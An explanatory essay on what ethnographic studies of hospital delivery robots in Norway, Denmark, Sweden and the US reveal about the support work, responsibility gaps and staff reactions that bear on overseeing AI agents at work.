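# What hospital delivery robots show about overseeing AI agents at work

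## Delivery robots, AI agents and the people who oversee them

A hospital delivery robot is a wheeled machine that carries goods through a hospital without a driver. It transports items such as linen, meals, medicines, blood samples and waste, which porters, nurses and kitchen staff would otherwise move themselves. Hospitals have used these robots for decades, and researchers have interviewed staff, followed the robots along corridors and recorded what people did when one got stuck.

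An AI agent is software built on a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text and can produce text and computer commands). It uses tools and accounts to carry out tasks of many steps with limited direction along the way. Organizations started using agents much later than hospitals started using delivery robots, so there is a shorter record of how people work alongside agents. Both robots and agents do part of a job autonomously while other people work around them, and people have to watch them, correct them and sometimes stop them. Studies of the robots may therefore help us understand how to oversee the agents.

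### One delivery, step by step

Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Robots Tilly and Mo set supply chain in motion* describes two TUGs, robots made by the Pittsburgh company Aethon, that carry boxes from a central storeroom to the wards. Someone in the storeroom starts each trip by loading the boxes and picking the destination on a touch-screen. Some newer TUGs can find a cart and attach themselves to it. At Froedtert Hospital in Milwaukee, according to Health Facilities Management's *Robots aid Froedtert Hospital's EVS team*, supervisors queue transport jobs and the robots collect the carts of soiled linen and waste. The cart still has to be in the right place. Lloyd and Payne (2021), in *Fewer jobs, better jobs?*, interviewed managers, porters, technicians and union representatives at five hospitals in Norway and Scotland, and heard that staff often left carts out of position in the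 waiting bays.

In the corridor, the TUG steers by a stored map and precise distance measurements, scans for obstacles, and plays a spoken warning before it goes around one. It still needs people's help occasionally. Vanderbilt University Medical Center asks staff to clear things out of the robot's way and not to bump it, since a knock can put it off course. If the robot is in the way, a staff member presses a large red button to pause it, moves it, and presses a green button to send it on. A single box on the floor can stop a delivery. A manager at a Norwegian hospital told Lloyd and Payne that a blocked vehicle just stands and waits, and that buying ten more would not help.

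The robot calls the elevator by a wireless signal and selects the floor. At Vanderbilt it has to ride alone because it needs room to turn, so people wait for the next car. St. Olavs Hospital in Trondheim at first gave its robots priority over everyone else using the elevators. A nurse there told researchers that a robot's recorded message had ordered her out of an elevator while she was moving a patient from recovery, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *An automated box on wheels*. She and the patient waited in the basement until the robot had finished.

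When the TUG arrives, it plays an announcement or, at the Washington hospital in AAMC's *Robots make the rounds*, sends a message for someone to come and unload it. A person then takes the goods the rest of the way. At Scripps's hospital in La Jolla, staff meet the robot in the elevator lobby and carry the meals to the patients. Robots that carry medicines and lab samples may also have locks. The Zena RX, a newer Aethon model in ST Engineering's *Transforming Hospital Operations with Autonomous Mobile Robots*, opens its compartments only with a PIN or a biometric scan and records who took what. At Vanderbilt, the trip ends when the person who emptied the robot presses the green button.

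The robot recharges itself at a docking station, but people have to clean it, and hospitals differ on who may do so. Lloyd and Payne found one Norwegian hospital where the robots' operators could wipe a dirty sensor, and two where operators could only restart a stopped robot and had to leave the rest to engineering technicians. At one of the Scottish hospitals, porters cleaned the outside of the robots.

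All of this is support work, the work people do so that an autonomous system can finish its task. It includes loading, unblocking, checking and answering the system's requests. A hospital can plan for loading and unloading because they happen on every trip. But robots need help in corridors and elevators at unpredictable times, and whoever is nearby has to provide it.

### The machines in use

Automated guided vehicles, the older kind of delivery robot, follow fixed routes. The five hospitals that Lloyd and Payne visited had between eight and 26 each. Each vehicle cost about £50,000 and could move carts of up to 500 kilograms. In Scotland the vehicles run in their own tunnels and use their own elevators. In Norway they share corridors with staff and visitors, a layout that is far cheaper to build but gives people many more chances to get in the way. St. Olavs was the first hospital in Scandinavia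 to use them, with 21 vehicles in 2006.

The newer kind, the autonomous mobile robot, plans its own route. The small robots made by the Danish company Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR) are an example. They came to hospitals from industry. According to The Local's *Robots put on scrubs and help out at Danish hospitals* (2019), they were by then covering up to 15 kilometers a day, carrying food, bed linen and sterile equipment.

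TUGs fall somewhere between the two, at least at Froedtert, where Aethon programmed the routes in advance and the robots steer around obstacles. Aethon now belongs to the Singaporean group ST Engineering, and its current models are the Zena RX and the T3, which can haul up to 450 kilograms. ST Engineering says that Children's Healthcare of Atlanta has the largest hospital fleet in the world, with 90 Aethon robots, and that robots at one hospital in St. Louis made almost 300,000 deliveries in a year. Froedtert's five robots made more than 78,000 deliveries in 2024.

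Moxi, made by Diligent Robotics of Austin, Texas, adds an arm for doors and elevator buttons. Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?* cites company figures of nearly 100 robots and over 1.3 million tasks since 2019. In August 2026 the company began rolling out a second version with faster perception and longer running time, and said it served more than 25 American hospitals (Diligent Robotics, 2026). One of them, Children's Hospital Los Angeles, has gone from two robots to three and passed 40,000 deliveries. When Proof News asked 14 hospitals that had deployed Moxi, five confirmed that they still used it and the others did not reply. Two hospitals in Washington State stopped using it, one in July 2024 and the other in August 2025. Management at the second, Tacoma General, wrote to staff that use of the robots "was not extensive". ST Engineering's material presents the same hospital as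 a success for Aethon's robots, which have logged over 32,000 kilometers there.

Most of these numbers come from manufacturers and satisfied customers, and they count trips but not the help each trip took. For example, Froedtert's director of environmental services estimated how much staff time the hospital's robots free by dividing the distance they had traveled in a year, about 9,700 miles, by a walking speed of three miles an hour. The result, some 3,200 hours, does not subtract the time a colleague spends watching the robots on a tablet.

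### Three kinds of overseer

Human oversight means watching an autonomous system, judging what it does, and being able to correct or stop it. That colleague at Froedtert is an easy example to spot because the hospital has assigned somebody the task. Norwegian hospitals went further and created a separate post for it. Two to four operators in each hospital follow the vehicles on a computer, usually from a control room, and are the first to respond when one stops. Assigned operators like these have some training, though often not much, and know that they are responsible for dealing with a stopped robot.

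The vendor, Aethon, also monitors its TUG robots remotely, from a 24-hour command center in Pittsburgh. When a TUG runs into trouble it sends an alert, and a technician can look through the robot's camera and drive it remotely. In remarks that appear in Yardi's *Medical Robots*, Aethon vice president Tony Melanson said that technicians resolve over 97 percent of alerts without help from the hospital. For the rest, they ask a hospital employee to move the robot or an obstacle such as a bed. The figure comes from someone selling the robots, and it dates from when Aethon had about 450 of them in the field. It also covers only alerts, so it doesn't count the times a nurse pushes a trolley aside before the robot sends one.

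Some vendors also station staff on site. Diligent kept engineers at the Washington hospitals for an extended period while it worked on problems such as the elevators. Atalia Lapkin, an intensive care nurse at one of the hospitals, told Proof News that Moxi eventually needed a handler to walk with it, and that staff joked about having a robot that always had a human beside it.

Bystanders also end up supervising robots because they happen to be nearby. At St. Olavs, the father of a terminally ill child found a robot stuck between some trolleys, rolling back and forth and playing its recorded order to move in the broad local dialect. It made him smile at a very dark time. He was also, for a moment, the person best placed to see that the robot had failed, though nobody would have thought it his job to act. Hospitals do try to prepare bystanders for this. Vanderbilt put up posters for visitors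 and gave staff a number to call if they noticed a lost or disabled robot.

Bystanders cause many of the stops that they can then fix. One manager of guided vehicles in Norway attributed 85 percent of the problems to people, mostly staff rather than visitors. That figure was an impression given in an interview, not a count, but it fits with what the other hospitals Lloyd and Payne visited reported about carts and corridors.

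### Workarounds, sabotage and responsibility gaps

Staff don't always help the robots. Some use workarounds, which are ways of getting work done that depart from the intended procedure. Tornbjerg and Kanstrup (2021), in *How socio-technical factors can undermine expectations of human-robot cooperation in hospitals*, studied a Danish hospital where MiR robots were supposed to haul heavy carts of cutlery through the basement for the kitchen staff. Eight of the 16 kitchen workers did some of the robots' tasks themselves because they felt they could not rely on the machines. They may have judged the robots correctly, since the robots did stall and abandon trips. If so, this was not under-reliance, which means trusting a system less than its performance warrants (over-reliance is trusting it more).

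Sabotage is deliberate interference that stops or spoils the system's work. In the same basement, frustrated workers switched robots off, locked them in rooms or poured food into them. Tornbjerg and Kanstrup trace the interference to the porters, who belonged to a different unit (a ward, department or team with its own tasks, pace and staff). The robots were meant to spare the kitchen workers' backs, but they gave the porters no benefit and slowed them down in the corridor. Stopping a robot is not always sabotage. A nurse at Vanderbilt who pauses a robot, moves it and restarts it is overseeing it as the hospital asks.

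A responsibility gap exists when a system causes or suffers a fault and nobody is clearly answerable for it. The gap can be legal or moral, but in hospitals it is often practical, in that nobody has the job of dealing with the fault. When a robot in the Danish basement met an obstacle it could not get around, it stood still and waited, sometimes while its battery ran down. A robot in that position stays there if nobody's duties include going to look for it. Kristina Tornbjerg Eriksen, first author on the basement study, later did fieldwork with 12 robots and 61 staff at three Danish hospitals. The resulting dissertation, *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration at Work* (Tornbjerg Eriksen, 2023), calls for a clear division of responsibility for the robots among the staff. *Robots in Hospitals May Create More Work for Staff* (Togeby, 2024) reports that, in practice, this means management has to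 name who maintains the robots and who gets them going again after a breakdown.

### AI agents at work

Programming is the best documented use of AI agents in organizations. Anthropic, the company behind the coding agent Claude Code, analyzed about 400,000 sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It reports that users average 20 hours a week, and that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, has more than doubled since late 2025. In February 2026 an earlier Anthropic study found little use of agents outside software work, as The Decoder reported in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The field changes quickly, so that finding should not be taken to describe December, ten months later. The session data come from the users of one product, so they are better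 evidence of what working with an agent is like than of how many organizations have one.

Suppose a firm's invoices charge some customers twice for delivery. A developer describes the fault to an AI agent and asks for a fix. The agent's language model produces a first step. The program around the model carries out that step with a tool, such as a file editor, and returns the result to the model, which produces the next step. This repeats until the model outputs a message that the task is finished. Claude Code's default settings require users to approve each action by hand, according to the Anthropic text in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

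The agent's request for permission is called an approval prompt. In the invoice case, the agent might show a changed line of code and ask whether to save it. It might then ask to run the firm's tests on the new version, and if a test fails, it will edit the code and ask again. Last, it might ask to send the change to the team's shared code. The developer can refuse any of these requests, or change the settings so that the agent goes ahead without asking.

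The developer in this example is an assigned operator who also does the loading and unloading, by describing the task at the start and checking the result at the end. A colleague who opens the shared code the next morning and finds it changed is more like the nurse at the elevator.

How far the parallels between delivery robots and AI agents go depends on why the robots ran into trouble. Problems caused by narrow corridors have little bearing on software. Findings about who had to help the robot, whether anyone had asked them to, and who gained from it are more relevant, because an organization has to settle the same things for an agent. Rasmussen, Schneider-Kamp and colleagues (2024), in *New colleague or gimmick hurdle?*, reviewed 40 studies of hospital staff and robots and found organizational matters at the core of most of the barriers. This supports the comparison only somewhat, because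 the review covered surgical robots and social robots (machines for company and therapy) as well as delivery robots, and it sorted the barriers into themes without measuring how often each one made a robot fail. Delivery robots also move slowly down corridors where anyone can see them, while an agent may take dozens of actions in a few minutes on a screen that at most one person is watching.

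## Ethnographies within one hospital: the same robot in different units

Delivery robots work in plain view, so a researcher can watch many people deal with the same machine. Several researchers have done this through ethnography, which means spending time in a workplace, observing what people do and talking to them about it. Ethnographies of a single hospital are a good way to find out why staff accept or resist a robot, because the machine, the manufacturer and the hospital's management are the same on every floor. If two wards treat the robot differently, the reason is probably a difference between the wards.

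### Medical and post-partum units

Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008) made the best-known comparison of this kind in *Robots in organizations*. They did fieldwork at a hospital that used a TUG, and compared its medical units, which treat acute internal illnesses, with its post-partum units, which care for mothers and newborn babies. According to *Assistive robotic systems in nursing care* (Ohneberg, Stöbich and colleagues, 2023), a review of 47 publications on nursing robots, they analyzed the material using grounded theory, in which researchers build an explanation from what they saw and heard instead of testing a hypothesis chosen beforehand.

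Mutlu and Forlizzi found large differences between the units and traced them to the patients, whose differing needs gave each kind of unit its own workflow, goals, social relations and use of space. The medical units resisted the robot because staff had little tolerance for interruptions and thought its burdens outweighed its benefits, and because heavy traffic and clutter in the corridors kept causing breakdowns. The post-partum units made the robot part of their routines and social life.

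Ohneberg and colleagues describe the medical ward as stressful and noisy because of emergencies and patient transports. Its nurses had a special relationship with their patients because of the illnesses they treated, and they felt that the deliveries took attention away from that relationship. Objects in the corridor blocked the robot, which sometimes collided with staff, patients or visitors. Some staff attacked it verbally and physically. The researchers recorded fewer of these incidents on the obstetrics ward, where nurses described the robot as helpful and friendly.

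Staff in all the units complained that the robot sometimes stopped in a corridor for several minutes, and nurses worried that it would be in the way in an emergency. Even a calm ward can suddenly need a clear corridor, for example when a woman bleeds heavily after giving birth. The complaint suggests that some of the robot's faults would have bothered people anywhere, while others mattered only on a busy ward.

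The units also differed in who did the support work. Boinot explains in *A robot as a co-worker?* that the post-partum unit always had a maintenance worker there to load linen onto the robot, because that worker did not also have to transport patients. Later accounts of the study contrast this unit with the oncology ward, where urgent work clashed with the robot's fixed schedule and its need for somebody to load it. Some of the goodwill on the post-partum unit may therefore have come from nurses who got the deliveries while a colleague did the loading.

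The staff remarks usually quoted from this research come from press coverage. New Scientist featured the study in December 2009, according to *Mutlu's work on robots in NewScientist* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2010), and the Bakadesuyo blog post *How do people react to a robot colleague?* appears to reproduce the magazine's text. On the post-natal ward, one worker called the robot "my buddy" and another called it a delight. A member of the nursing staff who disliked it remembered shouting, "Would you shut the hell up? Can't you see I'm on the phone?" The same person threatened to kick it in the camera if it announced its arrival one more time. Some staff did kick it, and more admitted that they had considered it. Others felt disrespected, and one pointed out that staff step aside for patients, while the robot "just barrels right on".

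### What an arrival announcement costs

The complaint from the person on the phone helps explain why the same robot could be welcome on one ward and hated on another. A TUG can't detect whether anyone nearby is free, so it plays the same arrival announcement to a nurse tidying a shelf and to a nurse taking instructions from a doctor over the phone.

The announcement is not addressed to anyone in particular, so everyone who hears it has to decide whether to respond. A nurse who responds must stop their current task, unload the robot, send it on, and then remember where they left off. If nobody responds, the robot stays in the corridor with the supplies inside, and staff may have to hear the announcement again.

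As a hypothetical example, suppose a robot makes ten deliveries per shift to each of two wards, one calm and one busy. Each delivery saves staff three minutes of walking and takes them one minute to unload. If the robot's announcement interrupts someone in the middle of a task, stopping and restarting takes another five minutes. On the calm ward this happens with one delivery in ten, so the robot takes up 15 minutes of staff time per shift and saves 30, a net gain of 15 minutes. On the busy ward it happens with seven in ten, so the robot takes up 45 minutes and still saves only 30, a net loss of 15 minutes.

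In a case like this, the busy ward's staff who resent the robot and the calm ward's staff who like it have both judged it correctly. A manager who looks only at the number of deliveries would see no difference between the wards and might blame the resentment on the staff's attitude.

The example leaves out mistakes, the most serious consequence of interruptions in a hospital. The roboticist Laurel Riek and colleagues note that emergency department staff are interrupted as often as every six minutes, which raises the risk of errors and preventable harm to patients. Ohneberg and colleagues cite earlier research in which nurses were interrupted more often as they had more patients to look after. A robot that adds interruptions could therefore do the most harm on wards that already have many.

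In Stanford Magazine's *Will They Eat Our Lunch?* (2014), the Stanford researcher Pamela Hinds describes co-workers who get so annoyed with robots talking over their conversations that they turn the volume down or off. On a ward that relies on the robot's announcements, staff could then miss a delivery that someone is waiting for.

The researchers do not attribute the anger to interruptions alone. Mutlu emphasized manners, saying that the robot behaved the same way everywhere, which happened to suit a relaxed ward but came across as demanding and attention-seeking on a stressful one. Forlizzi offered another explanation in Scienceline's *Artificial (emotional) intelligence* (2013). People readily see a personality in a robot, and where they meet it influences which personality they see. Staff on the maternity ward decorated the robot and sang to it, while caregivers on the cancer ward kicked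 and cursed it. Forlizzi thought the cancer ward caregivers were projecting the stress of their surroundings onto the robot.

These explanations imply different remedies. If the announcements caused the anger, it would help to have the robot send a quiet message instead. If people under strain were just taking it out on the robot, a quieter robot would make little difference, and the ward would need more staff. Comparing the wards cannot show which explanation is right, because the ward with the most stress was also the one where interruptions were most disruptive. The remark about the phone call suggests that the announcements were to blame, since the speaker was angry about one particular thing the robot had done at a bad moment. But it is only one remark, and people do not always know why they lost their temper.

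A study of an intensive care unit gives some support to the idea that staff weigh a robot's drawbacks against its benefits. Ohneberg and colleagues report that when the unit began using a robot to deliver medicines, the new procedure gave nurses additional tasks. The robot also broke down, which caused delays and extra deliveries, and the nurses became less willing to accept it. The study had no calm ward for comparison, so it cannot show that a heavy workload made the nurses less tolerant.

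An AI agent's approval prompt, like the TUG's announcement, comes when the agent reaches a certain step, whatever the person is doing. But the prompt usually goes to the person who started the task, who expects to hear from the agent. An unanswered prompt delays that task but doesn't block a corridor that other people need.

### Different occupations and changing views

Groups other than wards also see a hospital robot differently. In *Robots, Gender & Sensemaking*, Siino and Hinds (2005) studied sensemaking, the process by which people work out what a new thing is and how to deal with it. They looked at how workers made sense of a mobile autonomous robot, and how it mattered that men and women held different jobs. The effects of gender and occupation are hard to separate when jobs are divided by sex. If most of the nurses are women and most of the technicians are men, a difference between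 women's and men's views of a robot might come from their jobs, since a technician learns how it operates and a nurse mainly meets it when it arrives or gets stuck.

Hinds's laboratory also studied a service robot that carried medicines and lab results around hospitals. It depended on the wireless network to find its way and use the elevators. When the network failed, the robot froze and blocked doorways or halls. Hinds told Stanford Magazine that employees blamed the robot because they could see it but not the network. Hinds added that groups in the hospital understood the robot differently, and that this contributed to conflicts over whether to use and accept it.

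Blaming the wrong part of a system can leave the real fault unrepaired. A nurse who thinks the robot is faulty might push it out of the doorway and complain to the manufacturer, and the network would fail again on the next trip. Information technology staff could repair the network, but they do not work in the hallway and might never hear that the robot had stopped. People's views of the robots can also reflect their interests. The porters who interfered with the kitchen's robots in the Danish basement, for example, had good reason to see them as an obstacle.

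People can also change their minds about a robot. For *Hospital robot at work* (2012), Ljungblad, Kotrbova and colleagues studied how hospital staff reacted to RobCab, a squat lime-green robot that carried blood samples on an orthopedic ward in a small Swedish hospital in 2011. According to Scienceline, the nurses met it during a coffee break, signed consent forms and sent it on a first errand, from which it returned with a box of chocolates. Sara Ljungblad recalled that the nurses didn't much appreciate having it there at first and saw it as a potential obstacle.

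According to *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026), staff came to see the robot as an alien object, a machine, a worker or a work partner. The same person could move between these views. In Tornbjerg Eriksen's summary, the study suggests that people's perspective may change as they work more closely with the robot. Scienceline reports that nurses came to like RobCab because it did a simple chore for them and mostly kept out of their way, and that one nurse nicknamed it Kermit.

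During the trial, RobCab reacted slowly when somebody stood in its path, and people could not tell whether it would move aside. This caused some traffic jams, and people eventually began to keep well clear of the robot. Ljungblad pointed out that patients who have just had surgery do not want a robot to run them over. From a distance, people walking around a robot might seem to have accepted it, when they have taken over the job of avoiding collisions.

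RobCab doesn't show that resentment fades if managers wait long enough. The Swedish nurses got to know a robot that relieved them of a task and made few demands. In the American hospital, repetition was part of what angered people, as the threat about "one more time" shows. The Swedish nurses had also agreed to take part in a study and knew researchers were watching, which may have made them more patient than they would have been with a robot that management had simply installed.

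How people think of a robot could affect how well they oversee it. A nurse who sees it as equipment will probably call a technician when it stops. One who sees it as a colleague may be quicker to help, but may also take offense when it doesn't give way, as some of the American staff did.

### The talking vehicles at St. Olavs

The automated guided vehicles at St. Olavs are long boxes on wheels that talk only to get people out of the way. In *The secret lives of Automated Guided Vehicles (AGVs) at a Norwegian hospital* (2021), Søraa and Fostervold found that people had a strong sense that the vehicles acted on their own, and that their voices and appearance made them seem more "alive".

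Søraa and Fostervold describe what happened at St. Olavs as domestication, researchers' term for how people fit a new technology into their daily lives. They propose adding a fourth dimension, social domestication, because people at the hospital socialized with vehicles that nobody had designed for company. Søraa told Norwegian SciTech News that this helps people accept the robots and makes other new technologies seem less alien.

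The study is good evidence that a cheap recorded voice can make people treat a box as a character, but weaker evidence that the voice makes them accept the box, because the hospital had no silent vehicles for comparison. The voice made the dying child's father smile, but it also made the nurse lose her elevator and delayed her patient. As with the TUG, the recording's effect depended on what the listener was trying to do.

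The nurse at St. Olavs had to wait because the vehicles had priority in the elevators, even though her patient was more urgent than the robot's load. A friendlier voice could not solve this problem, because the elevator priority held her up, not an irritating announcement that she could ignore. In that situation, a person's better judgment is of little use unless the hospital also provides a way to act on it, such as a button that gives the elevator back to staff.

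### From one hospital to others

The main strength of these ethnographies is showing how a robot causes trouble. Researchers running a survey could have asked nurses whether they liked the TUG, but they probably wouldn't have thought to ask whether the person who loads the linen also has to move patients. The contrast between wards also rules out some simple explanations. For example, the robot wasn't too badly made for anyone to work with, because the post-partum staff worked with it.

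The studies provide much less evidence about how common such reactions are. Rasmussen and colleagues found that 11 of the 40 studies in their review reported animosity or skepticism among hospital employees that limited the use of robots. This count does not show what share of wards or workers felt this way. The most frequent reason for the hostility was fear of being replaced, a possible cause that Mutlu and Forlizzi's comparison does not emphasize.

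Vivid details also tend to get exaggerated when they are retold. In the text on Bakadesuyo, some staff kicked the robot and more considered it. In Scienceline's version, published three years after the New Scientist article, caregivers on the cancer ward "would kick and curse at it". Neither account includes the number of kicks, but Scienceline's wording makes this sound like a habit of the whole ward.

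The comparison also can't show how much each cause contributed, because the medical units had more interruptions, more clutter, sicker patients and less spare staff all at once. To separate these causes, a hospital could turn off the announcements on half of its busy wards, chosen at random, and see whether complaints fell. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* describes a seven-month field study on a nuclear medicine ward, where a delivery robot combined with a communication app had no direct effect on nurses' stress or on how far they walked. The number of walks nurses made was associated with their stress and with how interrupted they felt. This fits the idea that interruptions matter, but it also shows that a robot does not necessarily make them noticeably better or worse.

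*A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) warns that findings from one deployment do not transfer directly to another hospital unless the workflow and resources are comparable. Mutlu and Forlizzi's results support a stricter warning, because findings from one unit did not transfer to another in the same building. Companies have a similar problem with AI because their departments use it in different ways.

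Some of the findings also depend on the robots of the time. RobCab reacted slowly, and Hinds's robot froze whenever the wireless network failed, but engineers can fix both problems. By 2010, Aethon was using Mutlu's findings to improve the TUG, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Other companies have tried to make robots behave more politely. Moxi's eyes can turn into hearts, and its head turns toward its arm when it opens a door so that people nearby can see what it is about to do (Seattle Met, 2023).

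Those features did not win over everyone. At MultiCare, a Tacoma health system that gave up its 14 Moxi robots, nurses called them annoying and said they got in the way, according to *14 Robots Were Supposed to Help Nurses. The Experiment Failed*. The oncology staff had said much the same of the TUG. MultiCare administrators said the robots did not make financial sense, which could have ended the program even if the nurses had liked them.

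Changing where a robot goes may help more than changing its face. At the hospital in Aabenraa, Denmark, where Tornbjerg Eriksen did fieldwork in 2020, the TUGs drove mainly to the back rooms of the wards. The three newest could also pick up and set down carts without help, while staff had to load and unload the five older ones. Back-room routes and automatic cart handling should both make robots interrupt nurses less often, and neither requires a robot to detect that a nurse is busy.

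## Fieldwork in Danish hospitals: workarounds, sabotage and unassigned responsibility

The hospital in Aabenraa shares its management with one in nearby Sønderborg, where porters interfered with the kitchen's robots in the basement. Tornbjerg Eriksen did fieldwork at both hospitals in 2020. In 2022 she went to Odense University Hospital, where staff liked one of their robots enough to decorate it for Christmas. When a robot stopped in Sønderborg, no particular person was responsible for dealing with it. In Aabenraa a technician did this alongside other work, and in Odense a technical manager made it a rule to start on any fault within five minutes.

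### The basement in Sønderborg

The Sønderborg hospital installed two MiR robots in 2016, each with a hook for towing carts. The kitchen staff named them Prop and Berta, after a man and his cow in a Danish children's story. A robot with a cart attached did not fit into the elevator, so the robots could do only the middle of each trip. Kitchen workers had to bring the carts down to the basement, leave them where a robot could pick them up, and later collect them at the other end and take them up to the wards.

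By the fieldwork in May 2020, the robots had been there for about four years, so the problems were not just those of a new machine. Tornbjerg and Kanstrup draw on 26 interviews, 16 of them with kitchen staff, which come to about ten hours of recordings. Tornbjerg Eriksen also followed the robots from early morning to late afternoon, and kitchen workers took her on tours and explained which of their tasks involved the robots.

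By following the robots, Tornbjerg Eriksen saw things that interviews alone would have missed. The kitchen's deputy manager described a delivery as a simple job of seven steps, in which the robot drives to a cart, hooks it up and brings it back. The delivery in her dissertation took 28. The robot edged through a narrow doorway into the corridor and stopped when a porter came too close. Farther on, a healthcare worker stepped out in front of it, and it stopped again, flashed its lights and repeated "Please step back!" A kitchen worker then arrived with a cart of warm meals and could not get past. Both of them waited about five minutes. The robot then moved on and blocked the corridor again by making a wide turn to hook up its cart. It drove back with an angry porter stuck behind it on a truck. Several of these steps were known to only two of the 16 kitchen workers.

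The robots were working as designed each time they stopped. When a robot's sensors register a person or object nearby, it stops to avoid hurting anyone. This works well in a factory with wide aisles and trained workers, but the basement in Sønderborg had narrow corridors full of patients, cyclists, kitchen carts and porters driving fast. In one case Prop moved across the corridor to let Berta come around a corner, just as a porter drove up on a large truck. The porter braked in time and was about to back up, but Prop had already detected him. It stopped and played its warning for five minutes, and the porter could not continue until it had finished.

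The hospital had tried to prepare the corridors by dividing them into a lane for pedestrians and cyclists and a lane for heavy traffic, but it had not formally assigned the robots to either. With the developers, it also marked robot lanes at the junctions, but the robots often left them to steer around people and things on the floor. Tornbjerg and Kanstrup conclude that the preparations did little except raise the staff's hopes. People who had seen the markings expected the robots to follow them, and were more annoyed when the robots drove down the middle.

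### Doing the robots' work

The eight kitchen workers who did the robots' tasks themselves told the researchers that they could not rely on the machines. The dissertation also cites saving time as a reason. A younger worker said that older colleagues, who mostly worked mornings, used the robots a lot because the carts were heavy. In the afternoon, the younger worker had to put dirty dishes in the dishwasher and then refill the carts with clean ones, and could not always finish in time if robots brought the dishes. Another employee said that the staff needed the robots that evening but would leave them to charge because it was quicker to fetch the carts by hand.

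Distrust therefore doesn't fully explain the eight workarounds. Even a robot that never broke down could be too slow for someone who had a deadline and was strong enough to do the job by hand. But this workaround left people doing the heavy work that the hospital had bought the robots to spare them.

Rescuing a robot could also take longer than fetching the cart. A kitchen worker first had to notice that something was wrong and find the robot. If it had broken down, the worker had to steer it back to its garage with the joystick on its front. If the joystick failed too, the worker had to connect a smartphone to the robot's Wi-Fi, go to the developer's website, find the robot's map and mission list, and use an on-screen joystick. Staff tended to call the supplier instead. If nobody answered, they left the robots until the next day.

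Some of the staff who kept using the robots walked along with them to make sure the carts arrived. Togeby points out the irony that some employees had to follow robots that hospitals had bought to save people long walks. A worker who walks beside a robot doesn't have to pull the cart, but saves no time. The kitchen staff had become the robots' caretakers, without proper training and on top of their other duties.

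This was a practical responsibility gap. In principle every kitchen worker was responsible for the robots, so no particular person had to keep them working. Half the workers could stop using the robots without neglecting any duty, while the other half still faced the problems that had made their colleagues stop.

### Interference by the porters

The porters drove through the same corridors as the robots all day and got nothing in return for the delays. One complained that the robots took huge detours around everything and drove in the middle, so he had to slow down and stay behind them. Another said, "I'm always waiting for that damn robot!" Some porters put things in the spots where the robots were supposed to leave their carts, so the robots couldn't finish their deliveries.

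A kitchen worker suspected that the porters were also defending their work, because they had transported the food trolleys until the kitchen took over the job and gave it to the robots. This fits with the fear of replacement that Rasmussen and colleagues found in other hospitals. But the porters' own remarks in the dissertation are about being slowed down. Those remarks are better evidence, because the kitchen worker was guessing at the motives of a group that the kitchen was in conflict with.

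The interference also backfired. When a robot couldn't get around something a porter had left in the corridor, it stopped there and tried to calculate another route, which blocked the corridor for the porters as well. This made them angrier and gave them more reason to interfere.

Management had few ways to address this. The kitchen manager hoped that the names would make people gentler with the robots, and told porters who were rude to Berta to speak nicely to her, because "she can actually get upset." But the porters were complaining about lost time, which politeness would not have recovered. According to Tornbjerg Eriksen, there also seemed to be no formal rules about how porters should behave around the robots.

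Each robot had a large red stop button that anyone could press. The hospital could not remove it, because someone handling an emergency has to be able to stop a robot that drives out in front of them. But the button also gave porters an easy way to interfere, and a kitchen worker then had to notice that the robot had stopped, walk to it and restart it. The hospital had not made anyone responsible for what happened after someone stopped a robot.

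It is hard to say how much sabotage there was. Tornbjerg and Kanstrup write that switching robots off, locking them up or pouring food into them was "not uncommon", but they give no count. The dissertation adds kicking and urinating, and describes these accounts as "war stories" that the kitchen staff told about the porters. Such stories may be exaggerated, especially between groups who blame each other. The porters' hostility is better documented, because Tornbjerg Eriksen interviewed six of them and heard them insult the robots. It seems safe to say that interference happened repeatedly and spoiled deliveries, but nobody knows what share of the stops it caused.

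### A stopped robot on a map

The kitchen staff didn't know either. A tablet in the robots' garage showed them where the robots were on a map of the basement, but not what the robots were doing or how they were doing. If a robot went beyond a certain range, it disappeared from the map and someone had to search the corridors for it.

Suppose a worker sees on the tablet that Berta has not moved for ten minutes. The robot may be waiting for people to pass, in which case the worker should leave it alone. But a box may be blocking it, the network may be down, or a porter may have pressed the stop button. These all look the same on the map, so the worker has to walk to the robot to find out more. Even then, the worker may not be able to tell whether somebody switched it off or it failed by itself.

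Tornbjerg and Kanstrup found that the kitchen staff could not be sure whether an error was technical or caused by people. The staff knew from experience that something would eventually go wrong, and they lost trust in the robots whatever the cause. This made sense from the kitchen's point of view, since the cart was late either way.

The cause matters to the hospital, however, because a supplier can replace a faulty sensor, but only the hospital can deal with porters who press the stop button. If staff blame the robots for every failure, managers may pay for repairs or a newer model and find that just as many carts are late. Managers might also blame porters for technical faults. An AI agent's user would be in a similar position if the screen showed only that a task was still running.

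### A part-time technician in Aabenraa

The three hospitals differed in several ways besides who was in charge:

| | Sønderborg | Aabenraa | Odense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | May 2020 | July 2020 | November 2022 |
| Robots | Two MiR robots with tow hooks | Eight TUGs | Two MiR robots with cabinets |
| Load | Carts of dishes and cutlery | Carts of dishes and cutlery | Blood samples |
| Surroundings | Narrow, crowded basement | Some open spaces, but a cramped kitchen | Wide corridors on two floors |
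| Who dealt with a stopped robot | Any kitchen worker who noticed | A technician with other duties | A technical manager |
| Use by staff | Half the kitchen staff did the robots' tasks | Some kitchen staff took over transport to keep up | Staff used the robots all day, except for some urgent samples |

Staff in Aabenraa had a number to call when a robot stopped. The technician who answered spent much of his working time on the robots and could get immediate remote help from Aethon. Naming a responsible person was not enough to make the robots a success. The kitchen staff liked them when they ran on time, but had lost trust in them because they so often stood still.

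Much of this standing still was by design. To prevent traffic jams, the robots' programming allowed only one robot into certain areas at a time, so the others waited in the corridor until it came out. The staff did not know this and took the waiting for a fault. The technician said people would call about four robots standing in a row, but often he didn't need to do anything because the problem solved itself after ten minutes. He thought the staff had no patience and that the robots "just need a chance."

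The staff mistook the robots' waiting rule for a fault, but the delay was a real problem. One worker explained that when robots got held up with dirty dishes, a whole day's dishes could arrive in the kitchen at the end of the day, leaving the one person on the evening shift with more than they could wash. Explaining the rule to staff would have saved the technician some phone calls, but it would not have got the dishes back any earlier.

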